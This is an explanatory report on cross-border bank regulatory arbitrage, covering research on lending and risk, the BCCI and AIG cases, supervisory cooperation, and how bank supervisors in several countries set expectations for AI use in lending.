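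A 2011 draft of *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, which used almost the same sample, gives the size of the effect. It compares banks from countries with fairly tight activity restrictions (the 75th percentile of the sample) with banks from countries with fairly loose ones (the 25th). Banks from the tighter countries were 6.9% less likely to refuse a loan to an unaudited firm, but there was no difference for audited firms.

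Looser lending abroad was more pronounced among banks with weak home supervisors. In the draft, capital rules mattered only for these banks. The estimated effect was a 58.6% lower chance of refusal for unaudited firms, but it was statistically significant under only one of three ways of weighting the banks in a town. Ongena and colleagues suggest that strict rules do little to restrain a bank at home when supervisors enforce them poorly, and that the bank then lends loosely abroad too. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence on activity restrictions.

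The main weakness is that the survey of firms did not record which bank had turned a firm down, so the researchers assumed that firms dealt with the banks in their own town. In the Estonian town of Kuresaare, for example, they averaged the home-country scores of two Swedish banks and a Finnish one. They also counted firms that were too discouraged to apply as if a bank had refused them, and they had no data on whether the loans went bad.

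Readers may come across an early draft of this research, *Bank Risk-Taking Abroad* (2011), whose conclusion sounds like the reverse of the later finding. The draft covered only 13 countries and concluded that lax home rules led to riskier lending abroad. It relied heavily on a broad index that combined entry barriers with controls on credit, interest rates and capital flows. Later versions separated entry barriers from activity restrictions, which turned out to have opposite effects.

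Frame and colleagues looked instead at the banks, using two standard measures of risk. *Value at risk* estimates the loss that a bank would exceed only in rare bad periods. ΔCoVaR estimates how much worse the whole financial system's losses become when that bank is in distress. Value at risk was 11.8% higher and ΔCoVaR 9.8% higher for US banking groups whose subsidiaries were in countries with rules one standard deviation weaker.

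Almost all of this came from groups with weak risk management, yet groups with strong risk management were more likely to put subsidiaries in countries with lax rules. So the banks that used arbitrage most may have been best able to handle it, and the harm came mainly from a less careful minority. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a bank may choose lax countries because it already wants to take more risk. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues also report that groups with more arbitraged loans had more volatile share prices and contributed more to systemic risk, but these are simple correlations.

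Risk can also move back to the parent. *Cross-border banking, intragroup exposures and risk-taking* (Cuijpers and Vlahu, 2026), a working paper from the Dutch central bank, analyses limits on how much the companies in one banking group may lend to each other. If regulators relax these limits, a parent can draw on its foreign affiliates' resources and take more risk in its home market. The danger is greatest when the affiliates are large, well capitalised and subject to weaker liquidity requirements. In Calder's case, a loose liquidity rule in Frankfurt could free up money for risky loans in New York.

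### Reasons to think the harm was limited

The most direct challenge to the pessimistic view comes from research on bank takeovers. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) examines 916 cross-border acquisitions and 7,297 domestic ones between 1995 and 2012. The buyers in cross-border deals tended to come from countries with stronger supervision, more restrictions on bank activities and stricter capital rules, as one would expect if banks were escaping strict rules.

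They then looked at how share prices moved when the banks announced the deals. The target's shares rose more when the buyer came from a stricter country, and so did the combined value of the two banks. Taboada gives two possible harmless explanations. The buyer may be escaping restrictions that had kept it out of worthwhile business. The target may also benefit from joining a group with a better supervisor, because consolidated supervision extends some of the home authority's scrutiny to the target.

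Share prices are a limited test, however. They reflect what shareholders expect to gain in the short run, and shareholders can gain from dangerous lending if taxpayers will cover the losses. A rise in the share price therefore can't rule out such subsidies, which Taboada names as one of the dangers of harmful arbitrage.

Home-country rules explained more of the pattern than destination-country rules, and buyers from strict countries did not necessarily choose the countries with the weakest regulation. This finding is harder to explain away, because a bank that wanted to gamble at a foreign taxpayer's expense would presumably have looked for the weakest supervisor.

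Frame and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Karolyi, Taboada and John Sedunov, which found that lending from abroad was associated with lower systemic risk in the countries that received it, especially where regulation was poor. This need not contradict the result of Frame and colleagues, who measured risk in the United States, because a foreign bank could make its host country's financial system more stable while making its home country's less stable.

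Weak rules alone also attracted few banks. Houston and colleagues divided the receiving countries by how well they protected lenders' legal rights and property rights, and by how much credit information lenders there could share. Light regulation drew in much more lending where these protections were strong. It had some effect in both developed and developing countries, but a much larger one in developed countries.

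The strength of creditors' rights mattered more than most of the banking rules did, since even a bank that might like to avoid a strict supervisor needs courts that will make borrowers repay. In one analysis of total lending into each country, lending grew about 6 percentage points faster where creditor rights were one standard deviation stronger, and only 1.25 points slower where the bank supervisor was independent. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues similarly found that banks preferred to book loans in countries with a stronger rule of law.

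This makes one version of the race to the bottom less likely, because a poor country with slow courts can't attract much foreign lending just by relaxing its bank rules. But it also means the competition is most serious among rich countries with good legal systems, where banks would want to do business anyway. Houston and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest that international coordination could begin with the large developed economies.

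### What the indexes leave out

The studies' results are more similar than they would be if each study had measured the rules independently. All the studies use at least some measures from the same surveys, so a flaw in the surveys would affect them all.

The surveys mostly record rules on paper. A supervisor with the power to remove a bank's managers scores the same whether it uses that power every year or never. This can produce strange rankings. In the combined index that Frame and colleagues use, New Zealand, Canada and Hong Kong rank among the most lightly regulated places, while Mauritius, which they describe as an offshore financial centre, ranks among the strictest. This is partly because the index counts permission to sell insurance or trade securities as a sign of weak regulation, and many well-run financial systems give banks that permission.

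Some countries with weak rules may attract banks simply because they are good places to run a bank. Nearly a quarter of the US subsidiaries in the sample were in the United Kingdom, which scores as fairly lax on the index. Frame and colleagues found the same pattern after removing the UK, Canada and Hong Kong and controlling for the size and wealth of each economy, so the large financial centres can't be the whole explanation. But the index can't be used to tell whether a bank went to a country because the supervisor was lenient or because the law allowed a wider range of business.

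Enforcement is hard to measure. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues used a count of supervisory staff, which is one of the few attempts to measure more than legal powers, but it covers only the home country. Supervisory arbitrage would therefore barely show up in most of this research.

The estimate may also miss some of the movement of risk because Frame and colleagues had to exclude the Cayman Islands, one of the most popular locations for US banks' subsidiaries, for lack of data. They suspect that the islands' rules are fairly lax, so they argue that the exclusion makes their estimate too low, if anything. That seems right for the number of subsidiaries, but these data don't show how much risk the banks held there.

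A related difficulty is that banks chose where to operate in eastern Europe. Greek banks went mostly to the south-east and Scandinavian banks to the Baltic states. If banks from strict countries happened to choose towns full of young, unaudited firms, they would appear to have looser standards. In their 2011 draft, Ongena and colleagues tried to correct for this by using distance, creditor protection and EU membership to predict where banks would go. The results for activity restrictions and capital rules held, but the one for entry barriers became much weaker.

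Finally, the main estimates in these studies use data that end in 2014 or earlier. The best evidence of arbitrage comes from before the crisis, when banks held less capital and their home supervisors had fewer staff, so it may overstate how much arbitrage banks engage in now.

### Which activities moved most easily

Banks could most easily move a loan's booking to another country when they could assess the borrower from anywhere, such as when it had a credit rating. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues found that capital rules had less influence on where banks booked loans when the borrower's country was culturally distant from the bank's other offices, since the bank then has a greater need for people who understand the borrower.

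Banks already preferred to book loans in the borrower's own country, and in the main estimate strict capital rules there hardly deterred them, which made that country a partial exception to arbitrage. A bank that booked a loan somewhere less suitable to save capital risked knowing less about the borrower and making a worse decision, so the saving had to be large enough to justify that risk.

Changing the legal route of a loan was also fairly easy. The US banks in Temesvary's data could keep their customers in a country with a strict supervisor by lending to them from home. Subsidiaries take more effort to set up, but they let a bank do things abroad that its home regulator restricts, such as underwriting securities or selling insurance. This may be why activity restrictions had more than twice the effect of capital rules on where US groups put subsidiaries. Takeovers take even longer, because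 the buyer has to find a suitable bank whose owners will sell.

Lending to small firms moved least. Banks from countries with tight activity restrictions seem to have become less careful about whom they lent to in eastern Europe, but they still had to be near the firms they lent to. Ongena and colleagues cite US research that found a median distance of four miles between a firm and its main bank.

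## Does cooperation between home and host supervisors prevent regulatory arbitrage?

Cooperation between supervisors seems to have made smaller cross-border banks safer, but there is no good evidence that it has made the largest ones safer. A large bank has subsidiaries in so many countries that when two supervisors begin to work together, it can usually expand somewhere else. Supervisors have been trying to close such gaps for fifty years, usually after a failure exposed one.

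### The Concordat and the holding company

In 1974 the German bank Herstatt failed partway through a day's currency trading and left banks in other countries unpaid. The central banks of the large economies then set up the Basel Committee. Its *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), known as the Concordat, set out agreed guidelines for cooperation.

The Basel Committee's revised Concordat, *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), rests on the principles that no foreign office of a bank should escape supervision and that the supervision should be adequate. It divides responsibility for branches and subsidiaries much as supervisors still do, and it adds consolidated supervision by the home authority. A home authority that finds a host's supervision inadequate should extend its own or discourage the bank from staying there. A host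 with doubts about the home authority should discourage the bank from operating in its territory, or forbid it if the law allows.

The Concordat was not binding, and the Basel Committee's members undertook only to work toward it "according to the means available to them". The Committee recognised that bank secrecy laws could keep information from the home authority, and that a holding company that was not itself a bank could sit at the top of a group and obstruct supervision. Where such a company owned banks in several countries, their supervisors were expected to try to coordinate, but the Concordat made none of them responsible for the whole group.

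### BCCI had three homes and no home supervisor

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had this structure. Hong Kong's *Report by the Commissioner of Banking to HE the Governor* (1991) describes a holding company in Luxembourg that owned one bank there, another in the Cayman Islands and a third in Hong Kong. BCCI's managers ran the group from London.

Luxembourg's authority could not supervise BCCI properly because 98% of the group's business was elsewhere. The Cayman Islands did not supervise the banks they licensed, and the Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank and therefore as somebody else's responsibility. Until 1987, two auditing firms also split the work, so neither saw all the accounts. *The Regulators*, a chapter of the US Senate's 1992 report on BCCI, concludes that the bank chose this structure to avoid regulation.

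In 1985 Luxembourg suggested that BCCI turn its British branches into a British company, which would have made the Bank of England the lead supervisor. The Bank of England discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, one of its directors, later explained: "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate." That December its examiners spent a week in BCCI's London offices. One of them concluded that BCCI's real head office was there and that the Bank of England was in effect its main supervisor. The Bank of England still did not take on the role.

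The supervisors settled on a college instead. A British minister said that appointing a single auditor in late 1987 had made it easier to monitor BCCI as a whole (Hansard, 1991). The college first met in 1988, with members from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland. According to *The Regulators*, the members discussed BCCI's huge loans to a few borrowers but did not ask for a timetable for reducing them. A year later the auditors told the college that some of the largest borrowers had stopped paying interest. Neither Luxembourg nor the Bank of England made any specific demands.

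In early 1990 BCCI's auditors reported fraud. The Bank of England tried to rescue BCCI and let it move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, whose government had become the main owner. The Bank of England also withheld information from the Federal Reserve about BCCI's loans against the shares of an American bank, delaying a full US investigation by about eight months. The authorities closed BCCI in July 1991, when a New York prosecutor was weeks away from indicting it.

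The Senate chapter describes the Bank of England as an inadvertent partner in a cover-up. The British inquiry under Lord Justice Bingham, which the government summarised in Hansard (1992), found no cover-up or bad faith, but it did find that the Bank had been slow to act and had relied on Luxembourg for too long. On either account, a lack of information was only part of the problem. From 1988 several supervisors knew about the worst loans, but none accepted a duty to deal with the group.

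### The right to refuse a bank

The Basel Committee wrote *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) to ensure that every international bank had a supervisor that accepted responsibility for it. A capable home authority must supervise the whole group. Both the home and the host authority must agree before a bank opens an office abroad, and the home authority must be able to get information from that office. If the host finds that any of these requirements is not met, it can restrict the bank or keep it out.

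The host supervisor has to consider the home authority's legal powers, how that authority works in practice, and what past dealings with it have been like. The host may still admit a bank from a poorly supervised country, but then it has to supervise the local offices fully on its own. The Bank of England had avoided this responsibility with BCCI.

Under the Concordat, a weak home supervisor was mainly a problem for other countries. The 1992 standards gave banks a reason to avoid weak home supervisors, because a bank that chooses a country with lax supervision may lose access to the markets it wants. The United States had already passed a similar law in 1991, which barred foreign banks that had no consolidated supervisor at home.

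A host can use its right to refuse only if it knows who the owner is, and BCCI had already exploited that limit. In the mid-1970s John Heimann, then New York's bank regulator, blocked a BCCI-backed takeover because BCCI had no central supervisor and no consolidated accounts. BCCI tried again through another front man and later secretly acquired several American banks.

Hosts also risked accepting a home supervisor that existed mostly on paper. *The Regulators* warned that the American law still admitted banks from countries that attracted business with lax standards. A law article, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), argued that the new standards did not significantly improve international regulation. The Basel Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) was still proposing ways around the obstacles supervisors had met in applying the standards. Bingham was more optimistic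 and thought a bank founded in 1992 could hardly take BCCI's form or last as long.

### AIG had a group supervisor

American International Group (AIG), an insurer, got into serious trouble even though it had a consolidated supervisor. Because AIG owned a small savings bank, the US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which specialised in such banks, supervised the whole group. In 2007, European authorities accepted the OTS as equivalent to their own group supervisors, and the OTS convened a college of AIG's other supervisors.

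The danger came from AIG Financial Products, a unit with its main offices in Connecticut and London. It sold credit default swaps, contracts that required it to compensate the buyer if a loan or security defaulted. Because it was not an insurance company, insurance supervisors did not oversee it, and it could sell this protection without the reserves they would have required.

Many of AIG's customers were themselves engaged in regulatory arbitrage. AIG's annual report for 2007 put its swaps on the safest layers of debt at $527 billion, of which $379 billion helped banks, mostly in Europe, reduce the capital they had to hold. A bank that bought a swap could treat the loan it covered as much safer, although the risk had only moved to a company that held little capital against it. The swaps that brought AIG down were mainly among the remaining $148 billion and covered securities backed by American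 mortgages. In September 2008 the US government rescued AIG with an initial loan of $85 billion.

The OTS had the authority to intervene. Its acting director, Scott Polakoff, told the Senate in March 2009 that the agency should have made AIG stop selling the riskiest swaps years earlier and had not foreseen how much damage they could do. A host supervisor that checked only whether AIG had a group supervisor would have been reassured. It also needed to check whether the OTS, which was built to supervise savings banks, understood AIG's London unit.

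### How a supervisory college works

The Federal Reserve would set up and chair Calder's college. It would invite the ECB and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, and perhaps supervisors from countries where Calder has smaller offices. Large banks often have a core college of the most important supervisors and a wider one that receives less detailed information.

The members first sign an agreement on what they will share and how they will keep it confidential. Before a meeting, the ECB writes up its findings in Frankfurt, and the Federal Reserve writes up its findings on the group. At the meeting they compare their assessments, question Calder's managers and plan joint inspections. If the ECB is worried about a lending model that Calder built in New York, it can ask the Federal Reserve to examine the model.

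Each authority then makes its own decisions under its own law. The ECB can make the Frankfurt subsidiary hold more capal, but it can't give orders to the parent. If the Federal Reserve thinks the model is fine and the ECB doesn't, they can keep talking, but there is no vote or arbiter to settle the dispute. The ECB can restrict the model's use in Frankfurt while Calder keeps using it in New York.

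Supervisory colleges for banking groups based in the EU have more power. Home and host supervisors there have four months to agree on how much capital the group and its subsidiaries need, and they can ask the European Banking Authority to settle a dispute with a binding decision. If they neither agree nor ask for a binding decision, the home supervisor decides for the group and each host supervisor decides for the subsidiary it supervises.

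### Why home and host supervisors want different things

Suppose Calder has a risky line of business. Closing it would cost the American economy $200 million in lost income but avoid expected losses of $300 million, $120 million to Americans and $180 million to Germans. A supervisor that counted losses in both countries would close it, but one that counted only American losses would leave it open, because the $200 million cost exceeds the $120 million that Americans would avoid losing.

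Supervisors answer to national governments, so such calculations are hard to avoid, and they become much starker in a crisis. Haufler and Wooton (2018), in *Multinational Banks in Regulated Markets*, contrast Iceland and Ireland after 2008. Iceland guaranteed domestic savers' deposits but not those of foreigners, many of whom had saved with Icelandic banks' branches in Britain and the Netherlands. Ireland rescued both domestic and foreign creditors, and its budget deficit reached 32% of GDP in 2010.

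A host supervisor that knows the Icelandic case will want assets it can reach. It can *ring-fence* the local subsidiary by requiring it to keep its own capital and cash and limiting what it sends to the parent. Since 2016 the United States has required large foreign banks to put their American subsidiaries under a single American holding company with its own capital, and the EU later adopted a similar rule for large foreign groups.

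Ring-fencing protects local depositors, but it can make the group weaker. If Calder's parent is $800 million short and its Frankfurt subsidiary has $1 billion to spare, a transfer might save the group. A German supervisor who blocks the transfer may be right, since the parent could fail anyway and the money would be lost. Cuijpers and Vlahu also warn about risk-taking by parents, which is a reason for some limits in normal times.

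The threat of ring-fencing also discourages supervisors from sharing bad news. If the Federal Reserve warns the ECB early that Calder is in trouble, the ECB may lock up the Frankfurt subsidiary's cash and make the trouble worse. The Federal Reserve therefore has a reason to wait, even though the Concordat asks home authorities to inform hosts when a parent's problems are likely to affect them. A college probably works best when the bank is healthy and its members have little to lose by being frank.

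### What cooperation does to a bank's risk

For *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2022) collected supervisory agreements signed by 93 countries. In a working version with data from 1995 to 2013, they found some form of cooperation between 522 of 4,278 pairs of countries, or about 12%. Where they could identify the type, half the pairs had a supervisory college. About a third had only an agreement to share information and allow inspections, and the rest had agreed on how to manage a crisis or had a common supervisor.

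Countries were more likely to cooperate, and did so sooner and more closely, when a bank failure in one would do more harm in the other, such as when they hosted many of each other's banks or shared a currency. They cooperated less when they differed more, for instance in their legal traditions or in how they voted at the United Nations. Such countries lose more by cooperating because a single approach to supervision may suit neither of them. But these may also be the countries whose differences a bank can best exploit.

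Beck and colleagues then asked whether cooperation made banks safer. For each of 197 parent banks, they calculated the share of its foreign subsidiaries' assets in countries whose supervisor had an agreement with the bank's home supervisor. They compared this share with the bank's *Z-score*, which is the sum of its return on assets and its ratio of capital to assets, divided by how much the return varies. A high score means it would take an unusually bad year to wipe out the bank's capital.

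When the covered share was one standard deviation higher, about 45 percentage points, the Z-score was 24% higher. The whole improvement came from the smaller half of the sample, where the increase was 53%, and the larger half showed no significant effect. Splitting the banks by their number of subsidiaries gave the same pattern, so complexity may matter more than size. Among the smaller banks, profits became steadier but capital did not rise, which makes sense if cooperation mostly helps supervisors spot risky assets. The effect was more than twice as strong where the law required outside auditors to check banks' accounts.

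Supervisors may also sign agreements because a bank already looks shaky, which would make cooperation appear less useful than it is. The economists therefore used similar voting at the United Nations to predict which countries would cooperate, reasoning that a bank can hardly influence those votes. The result for smaller banks held, though it narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The data are also rough, because they record whether supervisors signed an agreement, not whether they used it, so BCCI's college would count as cooperation.

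### Where the lending goes

Cooperation between supervisors may not make a large bank safer, because the bank moves its risk to countries that the cooperation doesn't cover. *Cooperation Externalities* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022) gives the example of the Royal Bank of Scotland, which had subsidiaries in nine countries. In 2008 Britain had a cooperation agreement with only one of them, Mexico. In 2009 it signed agreements with Ireland, Poland and Romania. Excluding the bank's Argentine subsidiary, the share of its foreign assets under cooperation rose from 0.1% to 93%. Argentina was now one of the few places where the bank could take risks with less scrutiny, although nothing had changed there.

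Beck and colleagues looked for this effect in 113 banking groups between 1995 and 2013. They compared subsidiaries with the same home and host countries, such as two British-owned banks in Argentina. Both banks face the same local economy and the same British and Argentine supervisors, but their groups operate in different sets of other countries, so a new British agreement with Poland affects one more than the other.

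When coverage of the rest of the group rose by one standard deviation, a subsidiary's lending rose by 20%, or about $1.3 billion for the average subsidiary. The subsidiary funded this lending with debt, and its equity growth and return on equity fell. Loan-loss provisions did not change significantly, so the clearest sign of extra risk is the thinner capital. Data on individual syndicated loans showed a similar shift, which was stronger for riskier borrowers.

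In subsidiaries that a new agreement did cover, lending fell by about 10%. That estimate is less reliable, because supervisors may choose to cooperate where they expect lending to grow. Still, Beck and colleagues could not rule out that the rise in lending elsewhere fully offset this fall, in which case cooperation moved the largest banks' lending without reducing the total.

The published version, *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage* (2025), draws on 268 agreements and estimates that this shifting distorts a country's foreign lending by 21% on average. The distortion is larger where the supervisory framework is weak.

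The countries that receive the lending may not object to it. In their study of supervisory arbitrage and its real effects, Beck and colleagues compared 1,617 syndicated loans made between 1995 and 2020, matching loans that the same firm took from different lenders in the same year. Lenders whose banking groups faced more supervisory cooperation elsewhere made larger loans at lower interest margins. The increase was greater for firms with less debt, a lower risk of default or an existing relationship with the bank. Borrowers then invested more, spent more on research and made higher profits.

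The size of this effect is hard to believe. Taken literally, the main estimate implies that one standard deviation more coverage makes a loan about 24 times as large. Two lenders to the same firm rarely differ that much in coverage, so the real differences in loan size are probably far smaller. A measure that also counted how closely supervisors cooperated gave an increase of roughly two and a half times. The effect had the same direction in every check, but the estimates are not a sound basis for predicting how much lending a new agreement would move. The results on firms' investment and profits also rest on fewer than 300 observations.

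The lending here could go to safer firms even though the earlier work found a stronger shift for riskier ones, because the two studies cover different questions. One is about which subsidiary a bank uses for a given loan, and the other is about how much a given firm can borrow. A bank could move its riskiest loans to a lightly supervised subsidiary and also have that subsidiary compete harder for good customers. Even when a loan benefits a local firm, the bank that makes it can become more fragile.

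### Closing the gaps

The obvious remedy is for cooperation agreements to cover more of the countries where each bank operates. Beck and colleagues report that agreements typically cover only about a quarter of the operations of the banking groups they affect. In the 2022 paper, coverage was about 20% for Britain and South Africa but above 90% for Panama, Costa Rica and the Dominican Republic. Supervisors in those three countries belong to a Central American council whose membership closely matches the countries where the region's banks operate.

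Lending also shifted less toward a country whose own supervisor cooperated with the bank's home authority or with its other hosts. A country left out of an agreement can therefore protect itself by cooperating too, but this can set off a chain of agreements, each made mainly to undo the effects of the last. Beck and colleagues estimate that a random pair of countries would be 26 percentage points less likely to cooperate if both took full account of the harm to others. They suggest that, before signing an agreement, supervisors consult the other countries where their banks operate.

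Adding members also has drawbacks, because countries in a larger group differ more. What the countries cooperate on may matter too. In the model of Haufler and Wooton, two banks lend at home and abroad, and each knows less about foreign borrowers and so monitors them less carefully. If governments make it cheaper to comply with foreign rules, the banks lend more abroad, where they monitor badly, and taxpayers bear more risk. If governments make it easier to learn about foreign borrowers, the banks monitor better and most people probably gain. This is only theory, but it suggests that simplifying compliance across borders does not replace the need for better information.

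The euro area went furthest in November 2014, when the ECB began supervising its largest banks directly, replacing cooperation between national supervisors. *Supranational supervision*, the study that found the ECB stricter than local supervisors, also found that the riskiest lending moved toward the smaller banks that stayed under national authorities. Lending had again shifted to where supervision was lighter, this time without having to cross a border. Central supervision also made the large banks' risk models less informative about their borrowers, perhaps because the ECB pushed them toward a standard approach.

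## What do bank supervisors in different countries expect of AI?

Bank supervisors largely agree on how banks should manage AI, but as of late 2026 they differ on which kinds of AI their expectations cover and what happens to a bank that ignores them. US guidance from April leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks with little human direction. Singapore's new guidelines cover both. The EU has a binding law on credit scoring, but its main duties start only in December 2027.

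### The United States left out the newest AI

The three US federal bank agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued its version as a letter, SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its version as a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules don't count. A machine-learning credit score seems to fit the definition, since it turns facts about an applicant into an estimated chance of default. But the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because they considered both "novel and rapidly evolving".

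For the models it does cover, the guidance describes sound testing, validation (checking that a model's design makes sense and its results are reliable), monitoring and governance. It also addresses models bought from vendors. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It extends to federally licensed branches of foreign banks, so a German bank with such a branch in New York may need to consider it too.

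The guidance is also weak by design. The OCC states that it sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, summarizes the guidance slightly more narrowly in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), promising no criticism for non-compliance "alone". An examiner could presumably still object if a badly tested model had led a bank into reckless lending, but the objection would have to rest on the lending rather than on a missing validation report.

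The law still applies to banks' use of AI agents, even though the guidance leaves agents out. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and they may not discriminate, whatever software they use. But American banks have no common account of how to test and control an agent. In April the agencies said they planned to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request only collects views, so any new expectations would have to come later.

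### Singapore covers every kind of AI

By contrast, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital rules, lists generative AI and agents among the forms covered. MAS had consulted on a draft since November 2025, and industry groups such as ASIFMA (2026) broadly supported the draft.

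In its final guidelines, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) makes a bank's board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risks. It expects the bank to identify, assess and manage those risks from a system's development to its retirement. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), a bank is responsible for AI in its services even when another company built or runs it.

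The draft called for a complete inventory of the bank's AI, including AI from suppliers, and a structured rating of how much each use matters, according to Waystone's *Consultation*, a compliance firm's summary. The rating had to be based on the effect on customers and operations, the system's complexity, and how heavily the bank relied on it. An opaque agent that helps decide thousands of loans would score high on all of these, while a tool that summarises meetings would probably score low and need fewer controls.

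Banks in Singapore have until 7 October 2027 to meet MAS's guidelines on AI oversight and risk management systems, and until 7 October 2028 to meet those on life-cycle controls and on the skills and resources they need (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). MAS has already brought AI agents under its general expectations and plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on them would be useful, whereas the US agencies want to gather information first.

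Digital Policy Alert describes the MAS guidelines as applying at group level. This should affect banks headquartered in Singapore most, because MAS is their home supervisor. Calder's Singapore office is a branch of a New York bank, so its main concern is whether it can use the parent's policies instead of writing its own. During the consultation, the fund industry body ICI (2026) asked MAS to let global fund managers rely on group staff, policies and procedures.

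MAS lets each institution decide how best to meet its expectations, so there is a good case for a group framework that covers everything MAS asks for. A framework based only on the American guidance would not meet those expectations, because it would leave out AI agents.

### The euro area has a credit-scoring law and a letter about cyberattacks

In the euro area, the strictest demands on lending AI come from legislation. The EU AI Act's high-risk category covers credit scoring of individuals, but not fraud detection or scoring companies for business loans. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027.

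The Act divides these duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The provider assesses risks, documents the system, checks the quality of its data, and builds in logging and human oversight. The deployer must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Before first using a credit-scoring system, it must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. A bank that builds its own system is both provider and deployer.

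For banks, national financial supervisors rather than the ECB generally enforce the Act, and they must pass on findings that bear on the ECB's own work. The ECB can therefore examine whether an AI model endangers a large Frankfurt bank's finances while a German authority examines whether the same model treats applicants lawfully.

The ECB's most urgent demand of 2026 concerned AI-enabled cyberattacks. On 7 July Buch (2026), who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, sent *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* to the chief executives of the banks the ECB supervises directly. She warned that new AI models can find software flaws and write working attacks at unprecedented speed, and gave banks until 31 October to submit an action plan.

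The plan had to specify the people responsible, the resources and the timetable for work such as installing security fixes faster, watching networks more closely and checking that suppliers are ready. The ECB also postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 so that banks could concentrate on this work. It intends to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

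The letter could affect a lending agent even though it sets no conditions for using AI in lending. Buch asks banks to identify all their software, including components from other companies, and to review how much risk they accept from their own use of advanced models. ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a July statement from the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, also includes AI components in the list of systems a firm should keep up to date. The underlying duties come from the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, which already applies, and the statement's annex of suggested measures adds no new requirements.

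### Britain, Canada and Hong Kong

Britain relies on general rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for model risk management mention AI but don't create a separate regime for it. They have applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, but they don't cover the British branches of foreign banks. A foreign group's choice between a branch and a subsidiary therefore affects whether it has to follow them. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury also issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber risk, which Buch's letter cites.

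Canada's approach is closer to Singapore's. The Canadian banking supervisor published a final guideline on model risk, E-23, in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline explicitly covers AI and machine learning, and the supervisor expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models and give each one a risk rating.

Hong Kong has issued several documents on AI, each on a particular use or problem. In 2024 its monetary authority published guidelines on generative AI in services for bank customers. Shen's *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines to banks* describes them as non-binding, but they make boards accountable for AI-driven decisions. In 2026 the authority asked banks for long-term business plans covering new technologies, including agentic AI, according to Linklaters' *Asia Financial Regulatory Bulletin April 2026*. A circular on AI-driven cyber threats followed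 on 2 June, a month before the ECB's letter, according to RegAlert's *AI in Finance regulation in Hong Kong*.

The Hong Kong authority also wants banks to use more AI for some purposes. HKMA's *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) is part of an effort to speed up the use of AI against money laundering. One supervisor may therefore tell a multinational bank that it is adopting AI too slowly while another asks it to prove that the same system is under control. The two requests are compatible, but the bank may have to split its budget between them.

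### Why twelve sound practices are not a standard

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard setters, is the obvious body to bring these expectations together. In June 2026 it consulted on its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a list of twelve practices for financial institutions. GFMA (2026), a trade body for large financial firms, reported that the FSB expected to send a final version to the G20 in October.

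Four of the practices apply to the whole organisation. They include having the board set the overall approach and making clear who is responsible for what. Six apply to particular uses of AI and cover risk assessment, model choice, data, explainability, performance and human oversight. The last two cover cyber risk and suppliers. Almost all of this also appears in Singapore's MAS guidelines.

The FSB's consultation report nevertheless calls its sound practices a "menu" and says they aren't intended to set an international standard. This is partly because the FSB's decisions don't legally bind its members. But the Basel Committee's standards aren't legally binding either, and they have had far more effect. The Committee's members commit to putting its capital rules into national law, and it publishes reviews of whether they have done so. Its 1992 minimum standards also gave host supervisors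 grounds to turn banks away. The FSB attached no such commitment or sanction to the sound practices, and it addressed them to financial institutions.

The wording also lets supervisors reach different conclusions. The practice on explainability is to understand how different types of AI compare and, "if appropriate and feasible", to choose a more explainable one or add other safeguards. One supervisor could read this as permission to use an opaque lending agent as long as a person checks each recommendation. Another, following the same practice, could decide that a simpler model was feasible and that the bank should have used it.

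The FSB points out that a bank that follows all twelve practices still has to obey local law. The practices therefore can't give it *deference*, where one authority accepts compliance with another's rule as compliance with its own. They are more useful as a common vocabulary. If the Federal Reserve, the ECB and MAS all discussed Calder's AI under the same headings, their college could at least see where they disagreed.

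### One lending agent in three cities

Suppose Calder builds an AI agent for personal loans. The agent reads an applicant's payslips and bank statements, obtains a credit score from an ordinary machine-learning model, and writes a recommendation. A loan officer makes the final decision. The FSB reports that banks already use AI widely in credit risk but are more cautious about using it in core decisions that affect customers, so Calder would be among the less cautious banks.

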